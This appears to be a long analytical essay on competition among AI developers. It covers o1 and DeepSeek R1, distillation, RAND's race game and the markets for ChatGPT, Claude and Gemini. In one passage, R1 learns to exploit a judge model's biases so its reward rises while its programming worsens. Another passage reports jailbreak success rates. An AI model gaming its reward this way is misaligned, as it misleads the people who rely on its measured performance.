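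Money is not enough to take the lead either. In 2024, at least, capital could get a company into the race but did little to determine which company was ahead. xAI, which Musk founded in March 2023, was among the top three on the user-voted leaderboard 17 months later, and Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend can enter the market. But xAI has never led Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with more than 13 times the computing power that Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Grok-3 scored nearly three points lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index for 12 weeks in 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

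### Will the market shrink to one company?

If training costs keep rising, the market might eventually have room for only one developer. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two or more could. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI has some features of a natural monopoly.

Their main reason is that a model costs a lot to train and comparatively little to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company called Alder spends $1 billion training its model and then $20 a year serving each customer. If it has the whole market of 100 million customers, its cost per customer is $30. If a rival, Birch, trains an equally good model and takes half the customers, each company's cost rises to $40. Alder could charge $35, make a profit and drive Birch out. The effect is stronger for a general-purpose model, because the cost of one training run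 is spread across a coding assistant, a travel planner and a source of health advice.

But the advantage of size depends on how big the market is. With a billion customers, Alder's cost would be $21 if it served them all and $22 if it shared them equally with Birch, and a saving of a dollar wouldn't drive anyone out. If training costs had also grown tenfold, the figures would be back at $30 and $40. Whether the market has room for several developers therefore depends on whether it grows faster than the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra see rising costs pushing the market increasingly towards natural monopoly and rising demand pushing the other way, and they don't claim to know which force is stronger.

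Some other forces that helped internet platforms dominate are weaker in AI. One person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, so network effects are small. Conversations with users can help train the next model, but Korinek and Vipra don't regard them as the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that when each extra piece of data adds less than the one before, learning from data can favour the firm that is behind. They worry more that users stick with products they know, and that a leading developer could use its best model to build the next one faster.

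The strongest evidence against a natural monopoly is that training costs have risen steeply since GPT-4, yet no developer has been left alone at the frontier. By Epoch's scores, two developers in March 2024 had at least matched the frontier of six months earlier. The count rose to five that September and seven in March 2025, then fell to five in September 2025 and four in March 2026. In September 2026 it was five again, with xAI less than a tenth of a point short of being the sixth. Given the error bars, each count could be off by one or two. There is no sign that the group near the frontier is shrinking to one developer, but it hasn't grown since 2024 either, even though the number of developers past GPT-4's level has more than doubled.

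Prices in 2024 supported the same conclusion. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent. Many observers thought that the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models, which is what economists expect when several sellers offer nearly the same thing. DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if economies of scale and learning by doing were strong enough, OpenAI should have been able to use GPT-4's lead in capability and its own far larger number of users in 2023 to pull further and further ahead. He writes that this "simply did not happen."

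The crowded market of 2026 may stay competitive, or it may be at an early stage of consolidation. Korinek and Vipra note that the markets for many internet platforms also began with a first mover, a rush of entrants and years of heavy losses. Then the losses became unsustainable, most companies dropped out, and the few that were left earned monopoly profits. One early casualty in AI was Inflection AI, which trained two of the 33 models on Epoch's list of large training runs. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason for this deal and for similar ones with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai.

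How hard developers race depends partly on whether they expect a shake-out. In a market that supports half a dozen developers, a company that is six months behind still has a business, and its owners have something to lose from a disaster. If developers expect a shake-out, the runner-up's payoff shrinks towards nothing and the survivors' grows, so by the two-firm threshold, a much smaller gain in the odds of winning is enough to justify hurrying. Investors may add to the pressure, since a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars has a reason to want its newest model at the top of the rankings when it does so.

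## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1: how a lead passes to rivals and between countries

GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year, but OpenAI's lead from its next major advance was much shorter. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a new kind of model called a reasoning model, and said little about how it trained the model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a long account of its training.

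The case shows how a follower can catch up even when the leader tries to keep its method secret. It also matters to governments, because o1 gave an American company the lead and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, closed much of it despite US limits on chip exports to China.

### What a reasoning model does

An ordinary language model begins its answer at once and writes it a piece at a time. If a problem needs ten steps, the model has little room to detect a mistake in the third. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, where it can split the problem into steps, check them, and start again if an approach fails.

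OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for top US high-school math students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent. o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. Developers could now use extra computing power to get better answers from a model they had already trained.

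The announcement gave the scores and the general idea but not the training recipe. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. It wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, but it also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

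### What DeepSeek published

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe their method step by step in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with V3-Base, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had already trained, and gave it questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Without showing it how to reason, they gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and for setting out the working in the required format.

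The training then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (this attempt's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and only the reward for correctness is counted, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Comparing attempts with each other avoids the need for a second model, typically about as large as the first, which the usual alternative uses to predict how well an attempt will turn out.

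This procedure alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in them. The chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked examples. It later added training on general tasks such as writing.

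The paper also describes what failed. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve two smaller models' scores on AIME. When another model judged the quality of answers, R1 could learn to exploit the judge's biases, so its reward rose while it got worse at programming. A rival that reads this can avoid the same mistakes, which could save it a lot of money. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

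In a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. That covers only the training that turned V3-Base, a strong language model DeepSeek already had, into a reasoning model. It excludes the cost of V3-Base itself, earlier experiments and staff, so a newcomer would have had to pay far more.

### How close R1 came to o1

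The table compares R1 with o1 and o1's preview version. The preview's scores come from OpenAI. The others come from Guo and colleagues, who copied o1's scores from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model in mainland China. Nobody ran the models under identical conditions.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
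| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (software engineering) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

How long OpenAI's lead lasted depends on which skill and which version of o1 are compared. In maths, R1 was far better than the preview of o1 that OpenAI had released 130 days earlier, and about equal to the December version, which was 34 days old. R1 also matched the December version in competitive programming, but it was still somewhat worse at science and much worse at recalling facts.

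Some of R1's maths score may come from having seen similar questions in training. DeepSeek removed text that matched the test questions, but its method couldn't catch reworded questions. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model had finished training, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, close to o1's 12.0, which suggests that R1's ability was real.

Users also rated R1 highly on Chatbot Arena, the voting site whose rankings Korinek and Vipra used. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model once the site adjusted for the style of the answers. DeepSeek had become a close follower, but by September 2026 it had still never held first place on Epoch's capabilities index.

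R1 was much further behind on safety. Guo and colleagues tested several models with dangerous questions combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe answers 86 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for o1. Screening on DeepSeek's own service lowered R1's rate to 4 percent, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without that screening. The paper doesn't show whether DeepSeek spent less time on safety in order to release R1 sooner. A follower that matches a leader's scores in four months may not have matched its precautions, and its lag would look longer if those were included in the comparison.

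### How knowledge reaches a follower

Arbel and Tokson, law professors writing about US policy towards China, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that knowledge about AI is "leaky", and they use o1 as their main example. The channels they describe also carry knowledge between companies.

Published research is the oldest of these channels. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek also drew on public research. Its reinforcement learning method simplifies one from 2017, and by 2022 other researchers had shown that language models do better when they work through a problem in steps. Much of what DeepSeek needed was therefore available before o1 existed.

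Until OpenAI released o1, nobody outside the company knew whether all this would work at a large scale. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed it did, even though OpenAI kept the details secret, and that competitors then shifted their efforts to a goal they knew was achievable.

Knowing that something is possible can save a lot of time. Suppose Birch has five promising research ideas, only one of which will work, and each takes three months to test. If Birch tests them one after another, it will need nine months on average to find the right one. If Alder then launches a product that could only have come from the fourth idea, Birch can go straight to that idea and finish in three months, saving six months on average even though Alder has published nothing.

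It is harder to say how much o1 helped DeepSeek in this way. Four months is a short time to build a reasoning model from nothing, and DeepSeek's researchers were already working on reinforcement learning. They may have changed direction because of o1, or they may have been close to one anyway. Guo and colleagues also report an experiment that they say they ran before o1's launch. They used a small model from August 2024, which could not have learned from o1's output. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 8 percent for the ordinary version. If they did run the experiment before the launch, DeepSeek already had some evidence of its own that the method worked, but not that it would work at a large scale.

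Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Arbel and Tokson mention the poaching of researchers only in passing, and there is no sign that it explains R1. But the R1 paper marks several of its contributors as having since left DeepSeek.

An open-weight release gives followers the finished model as well as knowledge. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others use and modify it, so a developer that wanted a reasoning model no longer had to train one from scratch. DeepSeek also built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta in turn set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had developed R1, according to reports that Arbel and Tokson cite.

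### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and DeepSeek's paper shows how effective it can be. The company used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models to imitate them. After this training, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 73 percent on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47 percent. At least for small models, imitating a model that already reasoned well worked better than learning to reason by trial and error, and it took much less computing power.

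A follower can only imitate a model that somebody else has already built. Guo and colleagues think that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation is therefore better for catching up than for taking the lead.

In that experiment DeepSeek distilled its own model, which is a normal way to make a cheaper version of a product. The controversy is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says it included unintentionally. Arbel and Tokson point out that the finished V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which could have happened by accident or because DeepSeek deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

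OpenAI believes some of the copying was deliberate. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That may be true, but it would not fully explain R1, because OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and an ordinary customer could collect only the answers and summaries of the reasoning.

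Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions, but accepted that distillation is a legitimate method in itself. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

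These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much the three companies gained. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, but it is a total for three companies, and many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. The accusation also concerns Claude, not o1, so it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

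A developer can protect itself by keeping its best model private or selling access to only a few trusted customers. Followers then have nothing to distil, but the developer gives up most of the sales that would have paid for the model.

### How far behind the followers are now

Epoch estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. That fits its September capability table, in which the closest Chinese developers were four to six months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against applying that figure to other abilities.

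According to Epoch AI, even the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card in 2025 trailed the most capable models by a year or less. Epoch concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its model or offered something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

The real lag may be longer than these estimates, partly because, as Epoch suspects, some models may have been tuned to the benchmarks. The choice of test can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. R1's maths scores, for example, didn't show its weakness on facts.

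Chips may also matter more as a new method matures. DeepSeek used 512 chips for less than twelve days in R1's two main rounds of reinforcement learning. At that stage, the method needed so little computing power that many companies could copy it. But the leading developers were increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within a year or two. A follower with few chips might therefore match a new method soon after it appears and fall behind again as the leaders scale it up.

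Arbel and Tokson are more optimistic about the followers. They think the American lead before o1 came mostly from chips, data and money, and that o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could make their own advances. Their account fits the first months of reasoning models well, but whether it still fits in 2026 depends on how much recent progress came from new ideas rather than larger training runs.

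Some methods may also stay secret for longer. DeepSeek could reproduce much of what o1 did because a computer can check the answer to a maths problem. Guo and colleagues say they had no similarly reliable way to reward good writing, and call reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. If a company solved that problem privately, rivals could see from its product that a solution existed, but not what it was.

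In other industries, leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Both take enormous investment and skills that people learn on the factory floor rather than from papers. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because it spreads through research papers, paid access to models and hiring. The ideas do spread this way, but a frontier training run now costs billions of dollars, so a developer that knows how to do one may still be unable to pay for it.

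### When a delay holds back the follower too

Diffusion changes how much a delay costs. In the original example, Alder planned to launch on 1 March and Birch on 1 July. Alder would make $10 million a month until Birch launched and $3 million a month afterwards, so a month's delay would cost it $10 million.

That calculation assumed that Birch would launch on 1 July whatever Alder did. Suppose instead that Birch learns what to build from Alder's product and always needs four months to copy it. If Alder waits until 1 April, Birch can't launch until 1 August. Alder still gets four months alone, but they start a month later. By the end of July it will have made $40 million instead of $43 million, and from August its profits are the same either way. The delay costs $3 million, less than a third of the original figure.

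Hurrying is worth less for the same reason. If Alder skips a month of testing and launches on 1 February, it brings Birch's launch forward to 1 June and gains only $3 million.

The argument fails if another company is working independently. If Cedar will launch on 1 July without any help from Alder, Alder still loses a month alone in the market by delaying a month. Real followers are probably somewhere in between, like DeepSeek, which learned something from o1 but had its own research programme. Diffusion therefore does most to weaken the incentive to race when one company is clearly ahead and the rest depend on its discoveries, and much less when several companies are close to the same discovery.

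### The argument for a national race

Governments care about the lead for reasons other than profit. According to a passage Arbel and Tokson quote from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. The plan compares the contest to the space race and calls for removing regulations that slow developers down.

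Other members of the administration have applied the argument directly to safety. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused to deal with safety problems, it could end up under the control of Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. In effect, he is claiming that the first-mover advantage is large enough to justify racing.

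The Action Plan names a mechanism, as Lieberman and Montgomery ask of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage. But a country could also build the largest ecosystem with a model four months behind the frontier, if that model is cheap or free to download. The plan's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to spread AI widely as to reach the next capability first.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. The space race had a finish line in the first Moon landing, but in military AI each side can keep improving its systems indefinitely. A leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say that officials who mean this by "winning" should say so openly.

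They add that when the leader speeds up, it often speeds up the follower too, through the same channels that helped DeepSeek. A real race would also bring more espionage, and AI companies' networked data centres are easier targets than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets. On this view, an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any important industry, but it doesn't justify abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis in regulation.

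The evidence for this last channel is weaker than the evidence that followers catch up. R1 shows that DeepSeek closed a gap soon after OpenAI released o1, but not how far DeepSeek would have got if OpenAI had waited. A lead can also be valuable in a race with no finish line, since a country that is always four months ahead in finding software flaws could do its rival a lot of harm. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that the case for a lasting lead would be stronger if AI systems could improve themselves, although they doubt that the gains would grow fast enough.

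The United States once held a lead in a decisive military technology for more than ten times as long as the gap between o1 and R1. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Hiroshima had shown Soviet scientists that a bomb would work, and spies gave them details of the American design. The United States did not turn its monopoly into permanent control over the Soviet Union, which would probably have required starting another war.

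The comparison has limits. Much of the four-year gap came from the time it took to produce uranium and plutonium, and a shortage of advanced chips could hold back an AI follower in a similar way. A country also needs only a modest number of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. By the time an AI follower reaches one level of capability, the leader may have moved to the next, so catching up may never give the follower the same security.

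### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple game to examine when two countries would choose to race. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government. In the game, exactly one country will develop AGI first. Without knowing the other's choice, each country decides whether to proceed at a baseline pace or to go faster and give less attention to risk.

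The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B, which it earns by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. The expected payoffs to one country are:

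| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(1/2 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first that comes from hurrying (1/2 − x in the two-firm threshold) multiplied by the value of being first (A − B).

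Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 12. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone can expect 77, compared with 70 if both keep to the baseline. If its rival accelerates, it can expect 65 by doing the same and 53 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries will therefore accelerate and get 65 each, though each would get 70 if both kept to the baseline.

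If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 62 instead of 70, so both can now keep to the baseline without either having a reason to change. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will still do so, because a country gets 50 by joining the race and 38 by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. To stop the race, each country has to recognise the danger and also believe that the other will hold back.

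This trap depends on the assumption in RAND's game that a single accelerating country causes all of the danger, so a second adds none by joining in. If each country's acceleration took a separate 20 off the payoff, joining would bring only 30, less than the 38 from holding back. A country would then keep to the baseline even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if the danger grew when both countries raced.

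### What would reverse the result

A second-mover advantage would reverse RAND's result. If B, the payoff for finishing second, were larger than A, the payoff for finishing first, accelerating would raise a country's chance of getting the smaller payoff, so both countries would keep to the baseline. Even a B slightly below A could have a similar effect, and B should be close to A if the follower can build its own system within months, as DeepSeek did. With B at 90 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 2, so any cost above 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Arbel and Tokson in effect argue that A − B is small, while Hegseth in effect argues that it is large.

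Accelerating also loses its appeal if it doesn't improve the odds. Abraham and colleagues suggest that haste could cause minor accidents, which might turn the public against AI and slow the country down. Countries may also judge the benefits and risks differently, although the game assumes they don't. A government that thinks AGI would give it lasting dominance will accelerate even if its rival thinks the lead would last only a few months.

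Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose their pace again in every round until one develops AGI. Each round also brings ordinary returns from AI, say 10 for each country when both keep to the baseline, 8 for each when both accelerate, and 12 for a country that accelerates alone. With c back at 5, a country does better by accelerating in any single round. But the countries can agree to keep to the baseline, and to accelerate from then on if either breaks the agreement.

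Whether that threat works depends on how soon the countries expect AGI. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, a country that keeps the agreement can expect a total payoff of 160, and one that breaks it about 142. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping the agreement yields 80 and breaking it yields 81. A government that believes AGI is close therefore has less to fear from its rival's punishment. The rival also has to notice a violation before it can punish it, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much emphasis on ways for the United States and China to verify each other's actions.

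## ChatGPT and its rivals for users and business customers

A better model earns its developer more only if it attracts customers who stay once rivals have caught up. OpenAI has led among the general public since it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and ChatGPT still has the most users four years later. OpenAI also took an early lead in the business market, with about half of it in 2023, but Anthropic overtook it there within three years.

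### ChatGPT's billion users

ChatGPT had a million users after five days and, the bank UBS estimated, about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI has since reported weekly users. The figures below come from ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
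|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 15 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 57 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 29 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion | 17 million |
| October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

ChatGPT's growth slowed when competition was strongest. OpenAI neared a billion weekly users seven months later than planned, after a backlash against GPT-5 and as rivals gained ground, according to a report by The Information relayed in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). But the number of users never fell. It then jumped by 200 million in two months, according to an interview with Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, reported in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Better free service may have helped. When OpenAI confirmed the first billion, it also lifted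 the limit on text messages for free accounts and gave them a newer model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

Comparing ChatGPT with Google's Gemini is difficult because ChatGPT's figure is for weekly users and Gemini's is for monthly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives the Gemini app a billion monthly users in August 2026 and Meta AI more than a billion in autumn 2025, and warns against comparing these figures with ChatGPT's. A rough comparison is still possible, because everyone who uses an app in a given week also counts towards that month's total. Gemini therefore can't have had more than a billion weekly users in August, when ChatGPT passed that number. If half of Gemini's monthly users used it in a typical week, ChatGPT had twice as many weekly users.

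Anthropic's Claude was far behind both. In May 2025 it had 2 percent of ChatGPT's traffic, according to the web analytics firm Similarweb, cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that a year later, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer still judged Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product.

User counts overstate how committed people are to ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week and Gemini fifty counts as one weekly user of each. Most users also pay nothing. In December 2026, OpenAI had just over 100 million paying customers, including accounts that companies buy for their staff, or about one in twelve weekly users.

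### Business customers and revenue

OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). By then Anthropic had 32 percent and Google had 20 percent. The article doesn't name the source of these estimates, so they deserve some caution, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues show a similar change.

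| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Run rate around the end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | about $1 billion |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | No public accounts | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | No public accounts | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the annual and half-year figures from that filing, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure from an amended version. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from an audited statement that it never filed publicly. According to Cape Fear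 Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported it and the *Financial Times* verified it. OpenAI's 2024 revenue and both run rates are press figures, and the run rates come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025).

OpenAI's revenue was nearly ten times Anthropic's in 2024 but less than three times in 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion in the spring of 2026, eight months ahead of its own target, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Axios reported at the time that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, and by July The Information was reporting that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in total revenue.

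Nobody outside OpenAI can check either claim against published accounts. According to PYMNTS, the July report also puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $10 billion, $3 billion below the audited figure. The report's forecast of $25 billion for 2026 may therefore leave out part of the business too.

The order may have changed again since July. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only 47 percent in the third, to an annual rate of about $68 billion. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected Anthropic to recover with Opus 5.5. If he is right, business spending responds to the quality of the latest model within a few months.

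### Whether the two companies count revenue the same way

Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude through its Amazon cloud account, and Amazon keeps $20 as a fee. Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or only the $80 it receives. Its profit is the same either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under the first method. In accounting terms, a seller that reports the full price is a principal, and one that reports only its share is an agent. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would look closely at this choice.

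Whether revenue includes resellers' fees matters a great deal for Anthropic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that Anthropic records the resellers' fees as a sales and marketing cost, so its revenue includes them. If OpenAI counts only what it receives from resellers, a direct comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

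The possible error is at most $3.2 billion, the total of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs in that half-year. Deducting all of it would lower Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, to $13.1 billion, which is still as much as OpenAI took in during all of 2025. That deduction would be too large, because some of the money paid for ordinary marketing. Accounting therefore can't explain how Anthropic caught up, but it could change which company looks larger when their reported revenues are within a fifth of each other.

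Mixing run rates with annual revenue can cause a bigger error. Anthropic expected a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. Both figures can be right for a company that grows so quickly, but comparing the run rate with OpenAI's annual revenue would make Anthropic look about twice as big as it was.

### What could keep customers in place

Korinek and Vipra pointed out that direct network effects do little to keep users on ChatGPT. The economist Andrea Asoni and his co-authors agree, according to *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their article.

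A popular model might still benefit from the software that other companies build on it, as Windows did. By November 2023, more than two million developers were building on OpenAI's models, but the company's share of business use fell by half over the next two years. Any such benefit was therefore too weak to protect its position.

Learning from user data could also favour the leader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, so more users might mean more feedback and a better model, which would attract more users. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj wrote in their 2024 paper *Old Moats for New Models* that it was too early to say whether this would happen. Asoni and his co-authors think the loop is weaker than in search or social media, because a conversation is harder to learn from automatically. They add that a model trained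 on text written by other models can get worse.

Anthropic's rise is evidence against a strong advantage from user data. ChatGPT had about fifty times Claude's traffic in May 2025, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses over the following year. User data may still have helped Anthropic, because programmers correcting Claude's code may have taught the company more about programming than millions of requests for recipes would have. In that case, Anthropic had its own feedback loop in its strongest market.

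ChatGPT can also save what a user has told it, so someone who switches to a rival has to explain it again. The loss is probably small for most people, since they can ask ChatGPT to list what it has saved about them and paste the list into another chatbot.

Habit is probably a stronger reason to stay. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses the company's data on individual accounts to show that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, over time. This could be due to habit, or ChatGPT could have become more useful. The data also leave out how often the same people use Gemini. ChatGPT's user numbers kept rising during the months when Google or Anthropic had the best model, which is better evidence for habit.

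Default placement means putting a product where people will use it unless they choose another. Azoulay and his co-authors expected companies that own browsers and messaging apps, such as Google with Chrome and Meta with WhatsApp, to favour their own models this way. Google and Meta each reached about a billion monthly users, and PYMNTS counts the link with Google's search engine among Gemini's advantages. Weber and Renbarger reported that a US judge ruled in September 2025 that Google didn't have to sell Chrome, which let Google keep a valuable place to put Gemini.

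It is unclear how much of Gemini's growth came from placement, because its models also improved a lot in those years. Placement still favored the followers, because ChatGPT started without a browser or messaging app behind it, just as Amazon entered the cloud market without Microsoft's business software.

Integration into company software is the closest equivalent to what keeps Amazon's cloud customers in place, but most of the evidence so far suggests that it does little to keep AI customers from switching. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $1.6 billion each on average. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding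 long commitments so they could change suppliers.

Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud companies, which makes it easier to adopt because customers can add it to an account they already have. The same account may also offer OpenAI's models, so customers can drop Claude more easily too. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models over Claude.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with its customers' freedom to leave. By November, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $70 billion due within a year. With those bills to pay, it can't afford to lose customers for long, which gives it another reason to hurry with its next model.

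### What customers do when a new model comes out

Asoni and his co-authors surveyed 323 business leaders from various industries and countries in May 2025. Nearly 90 percent said their organisations used generative AI, and most of those used several tools, typically a combination of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini. The organisations may have been choosing the best tool for each task, and may also have wanted to avoid depending on one supplier while the technology was changing quickly.

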